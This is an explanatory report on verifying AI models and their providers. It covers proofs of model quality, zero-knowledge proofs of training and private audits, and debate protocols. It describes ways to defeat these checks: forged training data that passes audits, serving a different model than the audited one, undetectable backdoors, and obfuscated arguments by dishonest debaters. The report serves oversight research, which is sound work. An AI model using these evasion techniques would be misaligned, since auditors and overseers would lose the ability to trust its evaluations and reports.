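Verification is easy if the buyer knows that some model in the class makes no errors. The buyer then only has to measure the error of the seller's model, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples however complicated the class is. Otherwise, the seller must show that no other model in the class does much better, as the routing company had to show that no shorter route exists.

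Suppose each model in the class predicts that a parcel will be late if it travels farther than some cutoff. The seller claims that 10% of all parcels travel less than 50 km and are late, and another 10% travel more than 50 km and are on time. The buyer can check both percentages with a modest sample. Any cutoff of 50 km or more gets the first group wrong, and any cutoff of 50 km or less gets the second group wrong, so every cutoff has an error of at least 10%. A cutoff of exactly 50 km gets both groups wrong, so its error is 20%. This is why this method's guarantee is weaker and allows twice the best possible error, plus $\varepsilon$.

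Learning a model with a separate cutoff for each of $d$ regions takes a number of examples proportional to $d$. The seller can send a pair of groups for each region, but checking every pair separately would also take about $d$ examples. The buyer instead treats the seller's figures as describing a single distribution and tests whether its own examples fit it, which takes only about $\sqrt{d}$ examples. Such tests can work with few examples because they count repeated outcomes. With 10,000 equally likely outcomes, repeats begin to appear after about a hundred draws, and a distribution concentrated on fewer outcomes produces more of them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, without the seller's help, even estimating the best possible error takes almost as many examples as learning.

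Saachi Mutreja and Shafer later removed the factor of two. Their verifier needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ examples, compared with $d/\varepsilon^2$ for learning. If $d$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, this reduces the data by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. They also proved that verification requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ random examples for every class, where $d$ is now the VC dimension, a general measure of a class's complexity. No protocol of this kind can therefore reduce the dependence on $d$ below its square root.

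Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of models for which verification takes about as many examples as learning. Every model in the class predicts 1 for half of the possible inputs and 0 for the other half. Suppose the right answer is always 1. Every model is then wrong on half of the inputs, and the best model is the one whose wrong half comes up least often. To recognise it, the verifier has to learn which inputs are common, which is why it needs so many examples.

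A prover can also help a verifier that has a weaker kind of data. Some functions seem hard to learn from random examples but become easy if the learner can choose inputs and get their labels, for example by running experiments. In another protocol from the same paper, the prover runs the experiments and the verifier has only random examples. The verifier includes requests whose answers it already knows. The prover can't tell which these are, so the verifier can catch a prover that often lies. The protocol covers functions that combine a small number of parities (whether an even or odd number of chosen input bits are 1) and assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

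*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that, in general, verifying a class is roughly equivalent to running a distribution test designed for that class. But all the protocols above rely on classes with a simple mathematical structure, and none can show that a large language model is nearly the best of its kind.

### Proofs of training

A seller could instead prove how it trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this can't replace a proof of quality, because the training data may be skewed and even a flawless training run can produce a bad model. But sometimes the customer cares about the procedure, for example when a hospital is allowed to use only approved records. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a *zero-knowledge proof of training* as one in which the prover shows that it knows a dataset and a model that match its published commitments, and that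 running a stated training program on the dataset produces the model.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present a system called ZkAudit, whose training stage has four steps.

1. The trainer publishes commitments to all the training examples.
2. A public source of random bits fixes the order in which the trainer uses them. Otherwise the trainer could influence the model by choosing the order.
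3. For each training step, the trainer proves that it ran the model on the examples, worked out how each weight affects the error, and changed the weights accordingly.
4. The trainer publishes these certificates and a commitment to the final weights.

Training needs more precise arithmetic than inference because each step changes the weights only slightly. If the system stores weights in multiples of 1/4,096, a change of 0.0001 rounds to zero and the weight stays the same. With multiples of 1/32,768, the same change rounds to 3/32,768. In ZkAudit's tests on an image classifier, this extra precision raised the proving time for one image from 48 to 328 seconds.

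The table shows how the resources needed for these proofs have changed. The figures for Garg's system and Kaizen come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and those for VFT come from a review, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The hardware and the claims differ from row to row.

| System | Parameters | What one proof covers | Proving time |
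|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others (2023) | 1,000 | training a simple classifier | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for commitments |
| Kaizen (2024) | 10 million | one training step | 15 minutes |
| ZkAudit (2024) | 3.5 million | one step on one image | up to 5.5 minutes |
| zkLoRA (2025) | 3–13 billion | one fine-tuning step on one text | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 minutes for commitments |
| VFT (2025) | not reported | one fine-tuning step | 17–31 seconds on 2–4 GPUs |

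Proofs are feasible for the large models in the table because they cover only *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a few small matrices added to them. The verifier needs less than four seconds. But according to Xia and colleagues, proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, the slowest result in *zkLoRA*, 1,000 steps would take 69 hours to prove, or more than nine days if the prover has to make new commitments at every step. Training a model from scratch takes far more computation. If this thousandfold ratio held, a month-long run would take 83 years to prove on the same hardware.

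A proof of training rules out several kinds of cheating. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates, altered settings and breaches of quotas on particular kinds of data. The proof does not detect whether the trainer made up the data before committing to it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) leaves that attack out of its threat model and notes that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption.

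### Proofs of data provenance

A trusted party can sign data to guard against forgery. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proposes a system in which an authority such as a hospital signs a description of an approved dataset. The provider then gives users a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind a response is linked to that dataset, without revealing the records or the weights. The system doesn't prove the individual training steps, so it can produce a proof in less than a second.

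The shortcut weakens the claim. Namazi and colleagues describe a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Even if that holds, the provider may also have used other data, and a rule that permits only approved records would require proof that the provider used nothing else. The signature shows that the hospital approved the data, but not that the records are accurate or represent the patients the model will serve.

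### Private audits

An auditor often needs to know only how a model scores on a particular test, not how the owner trained it. In ZkAudit's second stage, the auditor sends a function $F$, and the owner computes $F$ on its private data and weights and returns the result with a certificate. The certificate proves that the owner computed $F$ correctly and that the weights match the commitment from the training stage.

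Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several such audits. Checking whether a film recommender ranked an item unfairly low cost \$0.42 with a margin of error of five percentage points, and \$10.59 with a margin of one point. Comparing about a thousand training images with a copyright holder's work cost \$108. The audits reveal the model's architecture but not its weights or data.

These audits work because the test is an ordinary program. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that there is no general way to keep the data private when a test has to consult a human judge or a laboratory. They also show that privacy becomes possible if the judge or laboratory signs each answer.

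Even a score with a valid proof can mislead if the model's owner knows the test in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built models that scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh examples from the same source. They forged the training data so that an honest training run would produce such a model, without breaking any cryptography or interfering with the training program. A proof of training and a proof of the audit score would therefore both be valid. Of nine published schemes they examined, three were vulnerable and three more would be if the auditor used public test data.

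The remedy is for the owner to commit to the model before the auditor picks the test, as in *zkLLMPoT*.

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the average prediction error, the difference in error between two groups of people, or how often the model refuses harmful requests.
2. The owner commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the owner.
4. The owner runs the model on them and proves the score.

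The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. For one text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these times by adding up separate benchmarks of each model's main operations, run on synthetic numbers. The auditor needs less than half a second to check the proof.

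To measure a model's accuracy to within two percentage points with 99% confidence, an auditor needs about 6,600 fresh examples, whatever the size of the model. If each example is 512 tokens long, proving the 13-billion-parameter model's score would take about ten days on one GPU. The auditor needs new examples for the next audit, because the owner has seen the first set. Like zkLoRA, the system uses commitments based on elliptic curves, so the weaknesses reported in 2026 may affect it.

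### Passing one model and deploying another

An owner could attach a proof of inference to every answer to show that it came from the same model that passed the audit, but this is slow. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) estimated about nine minutes per query for a large image classifier with the proof system it considered.

OATH, a system for auditing a model's fairness, postpones the proofs about clients' answers until the audit. Fairness can mean, for example, that the difference between the rates at which two groups of people get loans stays below a threshold. The owner first commits to a model and proves that it is fair on the owner's own data. Clients then get ordinary answers within a fraction of a second, and they give the auditor commitments to their queries so that the owner can't alter the records later. At the audit, the owner proves that the committed model produced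 the answers in a random sample of the records, and that the recorded answers were fair overall.

OATH avoids the problem of forged data because it tests the model on real clients' queries, which the owner couldn't know when it committed to the model. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of queries, and proving took 9.7 seconds per query for a model with 42.5 million parameters. *FairZK* (2025) reports fairness proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's in one set of comparisons.

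Sampling is enough here because fairness between groups is measured as an average. If the owner used another model for one client in a million, the sample would probably miss it, but the average would hardly change. Sampling is not enough for safety, because a single answer can do serious harm.

### Hidden behaviour

An audit can include a safety test, but Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety. The certificate covers an average over the auditor's prompts, while people usually want a model that behaves well on every input. Nobody has a formal statement of "behaves well" that a prover could prove. Some narrower properties are easy to define, such as an answer containing no address from a customer list. The provider can check each answer for these properties before sending it and doesn't need a proof about the whole model.

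The claim that no prompt of 1,000 tokens can make a model reveal such an address is mathematically precise, and the sum-check protocol could prove it in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the prover would have to add up at least $10^{5000}$ terms, one for each possible prompt.

Random testing is feasible but misses rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a billion, a test with a million random prompts has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. Random testing is even less likely to find a *backdoor*, a behaviour that someone has hidden behind a particular trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model.

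The theorem doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. In 2025, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Shafer and Neekon Vafa showed that this is sometimes possible. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function $f$, so that $f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$ for every $r$. The user picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x + r$ and about $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first to get the answer for $x$. Even if $x$ contains the trigger, the two random-looking queries almost certainly do not. The user repeats this with fresh random values and takes the median of the results, which removes occasional errors.

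This is a simplified version of their method, which works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function and the model is right on most inputs. A second method removes all backdoors from a model at once if the correct answers are close to a function that combines a few parities with large weights. Neither method needs access to the model's weights. The conditions on the correct answers don't depend on the model, so an attacker can't avoid them by designing the model differently. But the user must know that the task has this structure, and nobody has found a similar structure in the correct answers to ordinary questions put to a language model.

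*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, still lists as an open question when it is possible to defend against backdoors. A user who can efficiently learn a good model from clean data can simply discard the suspect model and train a new one. The institute is therefore looking for a natural class of models that users can efficiently defend but cannot efficiently learn.

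## Why do classical proofs fail when a check needs human judgement?

All the proof systems described so far need an exact description of the computation they check, such as a formula, a circuit or a program. Many tasks people give to agents depend partly on human judgement, which has no such description.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides which laws the company broke. It outputs one bit for each law. The direct way to check this output is to have a lawyer read everything. Suppose there are 400 pages and 50 laws, and the lawyer needs three minutes to decide whether one page shows a breach of one law. That makes 20,000 questions and 1,000 hours of work.

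### The lawyer as an oracle

We can model the lawyer as an oracle $O$ that takes a page and a law and returns 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The check is then a short program that queries $O$ about each page and reports that the company broke the law if any answer is 1. Everything in this program except the queries is ordinary computation. The prover and the verifier can both query $O$.

This model makes the lawyer's answers correct by definition. It also assumes that the lawyer always answers the same question the same way, but real lawyers do not.

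Checking that the company broke a law is much easier than checking that it didn't. If the agent reports a breach, it can name the page, and the verifier needs to ask the lawyer only one question. If the agent reports no breach, its claim covers all 400 pages. A verifier that asks the lawyer about 20 pages chosen at random will miss a single breach 95% of the time. The routing company's claim that no shorter route exists was hard to check for the same reason, but the sum-check protocol could in principle check it.

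### Where the sum-check protocol breaks

This example has one law and four pages, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The lawyer would find a breach only on page 01. A cheating prover claims that there is no breach, or equivalently that the sum of $O(x_1, x_2)$ over the four labels is 0. The arithmetic is again in the field of 101 elements.

The prover sends the zero polynomial in both rounds, and it passes both checks because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. The verifier picks 5 in the first round and 20 in the second. It must then compare the prover's final value, 0, with the value at $(5, 20)$ of $(1 - x_1)x_2$, the polynomial that encodes the lawyer's answers. That value is $-80$, or 21 in this field, so the comparison would expose the lie.

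But the verifier can't get this value by asking the lawyer, because there is no page $(5, 20)$. If the answers followed a known formula, the verifier could turn it into a polynomial and evaluate that. For the lawyer it has no formula. It could still calculate the value from the lawyer's answers about the real pages, as

$$76\,O(00) + 21\,O(01) + 6\,O(10) + 100\,O(11).$$

None of the four weights is zero, so the verifier needs all four answers. With 400 pages it would generally need all 400 answers, and then it could do the check without a prover. If it asks the prover for the value instead, the prover will say 0. The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol and SNARKs have the same problem, because they need a polynomial or a circuit for every part of the computation.

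A database is easier to handle than a person because its owner can encode the entries as a polynomial and give its value at points such as $(5, 20)$. *How to Avoid Debate* gives a protocol in which the verifier queries the encoded database only once, although it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. The verifier has to trust whoever computes the encoding. Computing it requires access to every entry, so nobody can do this for all the judgements a lawyer might make.

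### Proofs that relativise

A result about proof systems *relativises* if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Suppose the oracle is a lawyer who judges whether a page contains a breach. A prover can prove there is a breach by naming the page, whoever the lawyer is, because the verifier can ask the lawyer about that page. A proof system that relativises does not depend on how the oracle reaches its answers.

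Most results in complexity theory relativise. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time and another that leaves some of them unsolvable in polynomial time, so no relativising argument can settle whether P equals NP. Fortnow writes in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that, of the hundreds of results in the field over the next nearly two decades, only some about interactive proofs failed to relativise.

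Fortnow had not expected these exceptions. In 1986, he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some claims in co-NP, the class of claims that no certificate of a certain kind exists, have no interactive proof. One such claim is that there is no shorter route. Fortnow and Sipser conjectured that some co-NP claims have no interactive proof even without an oracle. Three years later, Fortnow and three colleagues refuted the conjecture with the sum-check method. Their result does not hold relative to every oracle. Fortnow attributes this to the method's use of algebra, which fits the example of the missing page.

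*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proves that the theorem IP = PSPACE fails with probability 1 when coin tosses decide an oracle's answers. Its example is whether an odd number of the $2^n$ possible $n$-bit queries get the answer yes. A computer with little memory can make every query and remember only whether the count so far is odd, but a verifier with polynomial time can make only a tiny fraction of the queries. Changing a single answer changes the correct result, yet the verifier will almost certainly not make that query. A prover that could convince the verifier before the change can therefore still convince it afterwards, when the claim is false.

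MIP = NEXP is a counterpart of IP = PSPACE for several provers that cannot communicate with one another. Together they can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, a class whose certificates may be exponentially long. The proof of this theorem also relies on encoding the computation as polynomials, and Chang and colleagues extended their result to MIP = NEXP. Adding more provers therefore doesn't help as long as they may all be on the same side.

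### The all-zero row

These negative results allow the cheating prover unlimited computing power. SNARKs only have to withstand provers with limited power, but Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that cryptography does not remove the obstacle. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed.

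Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a table of random bits with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns. The prover claims that some row is all zeros. They suggest thinking of each row as a molecule and each column as a laboratory test, with 0 meaning that the molecule passed, so the claim is that some molecule passes every test. For large $m$, the claim is false for about 37% of such tables.

A prover that knows an all-zero row can send its label, which is $m$ bits long, and the verifier can read the $m$ entries in that row. Suppose someone proposes a cleverer protocol for $m = 1{,}000$ in which the verifier reads only ten entries. Consider a company that knows a molecule that passes 999 of the tests, while no molecule passes all 1,000. The company makes a private copy of the table and changes the one failed result to a zero. Shortened to five tests, the molecule's row might look like this:

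| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real table | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Company's copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company then runs the honest prover's program on its copy. The claim is true of the copy, so the program sends messages that would convince a verifier reading the copy. The real verifier reads the real table, but it sees a difference only if it reads the one entry that the company changed. If the failed test is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the verifier reads that entry with probability at most 1%. Even if the honest prover never fails, the verifier would have to read at least 667 entries to cut the company's chance of success to one third.

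The company does hardly any more work than an honest prover, so restricting the prover's computing power doesn't help. But the company needs to know a molecule that almost passes, and a prover with limited power would have practically no chance of finding one in a truly random table. For random answers, Barbara and colleagues therefore use a computation similar to the odd-or-even example, but with only $t$ answers, few enough for the prover to read them all. The cheating prover flips one answer, chosen at random, in its copy and claims the copy's result, which is wrong for the real answers. A verifier that reads $v$ of the $t$ answers notices with probability at most about $v/t$. To catch the cheating reliably, it has to make a number of queries proportional to $t$, roughly as many as the whole computation needs.

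The random table also sets a minimum on how much the prover must send. Suppose the verifier may read a million entries, but the prover may send at most 100 bits. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ such messages. For any given coin tosses, the verifier could look at fewer than $2^{121}$ of the $2^{1000}$ rows across all these messages. A cheating prover can pick a row at random, pretend that it is all zeros and run the honest program. The verifier will almost certainly never look at that row. Barbara and colleagues prove that the prover must send a number of bits proportional to $m$, even if the number of queries grows like any fixed power of $m$.

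Both limits apply to conversations as well as to certificates. They rule out a method that works for every oracle, but not methods that exploit some structure in the answers. In slides about the result, Barbara and colleagues point out that if an oracle is easy to predict, the parties can learn to predict it and then use an ordinary SNARK.

A lawyer's answers are far from random. For example, most pages in a file of routine invoices show no breach, and a decent model could predict that. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of checking the company's records in less than 1,000 hours, but it shows that any such check has to rely on some assumption about the lawyer, the records or the prover. The claim that the company broke no law is a difficult case because one different answer out of 20,000 would make it false.

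### Must a proof relativise to matter for AI safety?

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have proposed a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise, meaning that it holds for any oracle, to be relevant to AI safety. Both *How to Avoid Debate* and Guan and colleagues cite this rule as motivation. The argument is that the verifier is ultimately a person. One can ask a person questions, but nobody has a circuit for a person or can evaluate one at the points of a finite field. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, which is another reason to prefer results that relativise.

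The negative results about oracles apply more directly when a lawyer has to judge the records, because the oracle is then part of the actual task. Oracle results have misled people before. Fortnow and Sipser's conjecture was wrong, and Chang and colleagues concluded that results about random oracles should not discourage anyone from trying to prove the opposite in the real world. In those cases, though, the oracle was a thought experiment about a world without one. The argument is weaker where it requires a proof to work for every possible oracle, because the verifier only needs it to work for this lawyer.

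The institute's researchers call the rule a heuristic, partly because they have no exact definition of a "non-relativising result". They would welcome an application that breaks the rule, since techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful.

They also say that relativising is not enough. If the prover and the verifier share one oracle, the model captures human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machine's own intuition. An AI system might detect that a contract clause is illegal without being able to explain why. They use a second oracle to model this as well.

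Finally, they restrict the rule to messy settings where the verifier is something like a human. Other techniques can work when a stronger verifier is available. Their example is research on self-proving models, which learn to prove their answers to a verifier that follows a fixed algorithm.

### Work that needs no human judge

That last exception covers a large share of what agents do. A test suite for software is itself a program, so a SNARK can prove that a piece of code passes it. In formal mathematics, a program such as Lean's proof checker examines every step. The delivery route is another example, because its length can be calculated with arithmetic. For such tasks, it doesn't matter that sum-check fails to relativise, and applying the rule strictly would exclude some of the most useful tools available.

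Someone must still judge at the start whether the tests or the formal statement express what they want. But they need to do this only once for each specification, rather than for each answer. If a company uses the same tests for 10,000 changes to its software, it can justify reviewing those tests carefully. This advantage disappears if the agent writes new tests for every change.

Many tasks mix calculation with judgement. An ordinary proof can establish whether anyone worked more than 48 hours in a week, because that can be calculated from timesheets, but the lawyer has to judge whether a manager took reasonable care. If three quarters of the 20,000 questions were calculations, the lawyer would still have 5,000 to answer, which would take 250 hours.

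A developer could train a model to imitate the lawyer and answer the remaining questions. The model is a circuit, so sum-check and SNARKs work again, but they prove only what the model would output. To check the claim against the lawyer's own judgement while asking the lawyer fewer questions, the verifier needs an addition such as a second prover that argues the other side, or a way of combining the lawyer's answers that tolerates a few errors.

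## Can competing agents expose each other's errors?

A verifier that trusts neither of two agents can still use a disagreement between them to find an error. Suppose two companies run the same route-planning program on the same 200 stops and report different results. At least one is wrong, and the verifier can find out which by checking a single step of the program.

### Halving the disputed computation

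Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method, which they called *refereed delegation*. Two parties run the same program, and a referee with little computing power settles any dispute. Say the program takes $2^{20}$ steps, about a million. The computer's *state* after each step is the complete contents of its memory. Both parties start from the same state, so if their results differ, their states must match before some step and differ after it. The referee finds that step.

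1. It asks both parties for a hash of the state at the midpoint, after step 524,288.
2. If the hashes match, the parties still agreed at the midpoint, so the referee keeps the second half. If the hashes differ, it keeps the first half.
3. It repeats this with the remaining stretch. After 20 rounds, one step is left.
4. The parties reveal the state they agreed on before that step. The referee carries out the step and sees whose next state is right.

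The 40 hashes take up 1,280 bytes. If the hashes are roots of hash trees, the parties need to open only the few memory cells that the step uses.

An honest party always wins unless its opponent can find two states with the same hash. The honest party's hashes are all correct, so any state both parties agree on is correct, and the referee's calculation of the next state must match the honest party's. One honest party is enough, however many take part, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. If all the parties report the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the referee does not detect the error.

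The method also works when the program consults an oracle, such as a lawyer. If the disputed step is a question to the lawyer, the referee can ask the lawyer the same question.

### Verde and reproducible arithmetic

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. Each state includes all the model's weights, and hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters. The parties can't do this after every training step, so they save a limited number of checkpoints. When a dispute arises, they rerun only the stretch between the last checkpoint they agree on and the next one, saving finer checkpoints as they go. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training run, but each party must store a few hundred gigabytes.

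Once the referee knows which training step is in dispute, it compares hashes of that step's individual operations, such as matrix products, and finds the first one on which the parties differ. It then recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

All this depends on honest parties getting identical results, down to the last bit. But two honest runs can round differently if they add the same numbers in different orders, and a difference in even the last digit changes the hash completely. The referee would then convict one of two honest parties. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order in which GPUs add numbers. For a matrix product, the GPU can still compute all the entries in parallel, but it must add up the terms of each entry in sequence.

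On an Nvidia A100, the RepOps library made inference with an eight-billion-parameter model take 98% longer. Two parties running the model with RepOps together use about four times as much computing as one ordinary run, compared with 70 to 95 times for FlashProve's certificates. This comparison somewhat favours Verde, because RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, while companies usually serve large models in shorter number formats on many GPUs. FlashProve also needs no second party, whereas Verde's customer has to find two providers that are unlikely to collude or suffer the same fault, as they might if both rented space in one data centre.

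### Debate and alternating moves

Unlike refereed delegation, which requires both parties to run the same program, *debate* lets them argue for different answers to any question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge, with one side's gain being the other's loss.

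Debate makes the routing claim easy to check in principle. The company's agent says that no shorter route exists, and a rival agent tries to produce one. If the rival succeeds, the scheduling agent only has to add up the lengths to confirm that the new route is shorter.

Longer debates can settle more complicated claims. Suppose a client's agent claims that there is a draft contract $x$ such that, for every dispute $y$ that might arise, a lawyer $O$ would side with the client:

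$$\exists x\, \forall y : O(x, y) = 1.$$

Suppose an agent claims that at least one of 1,000 possible drafts would survive all 1,000 possible disputes. Checking this directly could take a million questions to a lawyer, one for each pair of draft and dispute. In a debate, the agent picks a draft, its opponent then picks a dispute, and the judge asks the lawyer about only that pair. If the claim is true, the agent can win by picking a draft that survives every dispute. If the claim is false, the opponent can always win, because every draft has a dispute that defeats it.

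Each additional "there is" in the formula gives the defender another move, and each additional "for every" gives the opponent one. Formulas with a polynomial number of these alternations can express every problem in PSPACE, so a polynomial-time judge can decide any of these problems by watching two perfect debaters. The judge can't decide problems outside PSPACE this way, just as it can't with a single prover.

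Unlike sum-check, this argument relativises, meaning that it holds with any oracle. The debaters choose a real contract and a real dispute, so the judge never needs the lawyer's opinion at a point such as $(5, 20)$, which doesn't correspond to any real page.

Perfect debaters may need exponential time. Irving and colleagues base the practical case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say must be tested by experiment in each setting.

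### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computing than the task itself. Suppose some steps of a program put a question to a human. One debater writes down the whole computation, including the answers it expects from the human. The other points to one supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that step.

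For the company's records, the defender would write out all 20,000 answers about pages and laws, and the opponent would name one it considers wrong. The lawyer would check only that answer, which would take three minutes instead of the 1,000 hours needed to check them all. Both agents must be able to predict the lawyer's answers accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be too strong a requirement.

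The table gives the bounds, up to constant factors. $S$ is the amount of memory the program uses.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Human queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's answers are fixed | $T \log T$ | $S \log T$ | constant |
| Fixed answers, with cross-examination | $T \log T$ | $l \log T$ | constant |
| Variable answers, with cross-examination | $K^2 T \log T$ | $K^2 + l \log T$ | $K^2$ |

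In the first protocol, the defender states what the memory contains halfway through the computation and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until the dispute is about a single step. *Cross-examination*, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020, lets the parties question independent copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. With a language model, deleting the earlier messages before asking the next question is enough to create such a copy. The verifier can also read selected parts of the written computation instead of all of it.

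In the third protocol, the human's answers can vary, so the defender states a probability for each one. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an agent reviewing studies of caffeine and learning says that a human would find a serious flaw in one study with probability 3/4. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks many people, and the defender wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 3/4.

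The number $K$ measures how sensitive the result is to the answers. If each answer's probability changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final result changes by at most $K\varepsilon$. The method saves human work only when $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. In the company example, one mistaken "breach" among 20,000 answers changes the result, so $K$ is about 20,000 and $K^2$ is about 400 million, far more than the original number of questions. Even for $K = 1$, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of one judgement, though a version tuned for practice could probably use far fewer.

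*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge may not need to read much of a debate either. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, the defender writes down the value of every gate and the opponent points to a wrong one. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate, one for its claimed value and two for its inputs. More generally, the problems that efficient debates can decide are exactly those for which the judge can read a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. (The theorem allows the circuit a fixed string of extra help for each input length.) These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They also measure the judge's work only in bits read, and a single bit may still stand for a difficult human judgement.

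### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step can take too long. A debater could instead divide its claim into a few large subclaims and let the opponent pick one to attack. The debater would then divide that subclaim further, and they would continue until the judge can settle what is left. This explores only one branch of the argument, but it lets a dishonest debater hide a mistake that nobody can find.

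Suppose $N$ is the product of two large secret primes, and a dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime. If $N$ is not prime, it has a factor between 2 and $\sqrt{N}$, so the debater divides the numbers in that interval into 1,000 ranges and makes 1,000 subclaims, each stating that one range contains no factor of $N$. Exactly one subclaim is false. Both debaters can run a standard test that shows $N$ is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and neither debater can feasibly find one.

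The opponent now has to choose a range to attack. It will pick the right one about once in a thousand attempts, and even then the debater divides that range into 1,000 smaller ones. An honest opponent will almost certainly end up attacking a true statement and lose, although it knows the original claim is false. To the judge, this looks the same as a debate in which the original claim was true.

The judge could run the test itself in this example, which only illustrates the structure. But such arguments had appeared in practical experiments with debate before Barnes and Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which it can't do.

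### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the false subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected an error in the preprint's definition of stability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. In this version, a *prover* argues for an answer, and an *estimator* only assigns probabilities.

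1. The prover answers a question with yes or no. The estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random with this probability and pays the prover a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then divides the claim into $q$ subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
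4. The protocol draws one combination using these probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim above. If the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction that the prover predicted, the estimator pays the prover an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the parties repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
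6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. The payment depends on the difference between the human's answer and the estimate.

Suppose the prover again dishonestly claims that $N$ is prime, this time with ten ranges. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0. It can't identify the range that contains the factor, so its estimate is that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be that one. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true. Every combination the protocol can draw contains one false subclaim, which is consistent with the original estimate of 0, so the prover gains nothing.

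The prover now picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the range contains no factor, the estimate was off by 0.1 and the prover can gain that much. If it contains the factor, the prover loses 0.9. Since the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, its expected gain is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. An honest prover with a true claim is in a better position because it knows the right answer to every subclaim and can pick the one where the estimate is furthest off.

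### The stability condition

A dishonest estimator can spread one large error over many subclaims, so that each probability is only slightly wrong and the prover has no large error to point out. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend on every detail. A division into subclaims is *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors are combined.

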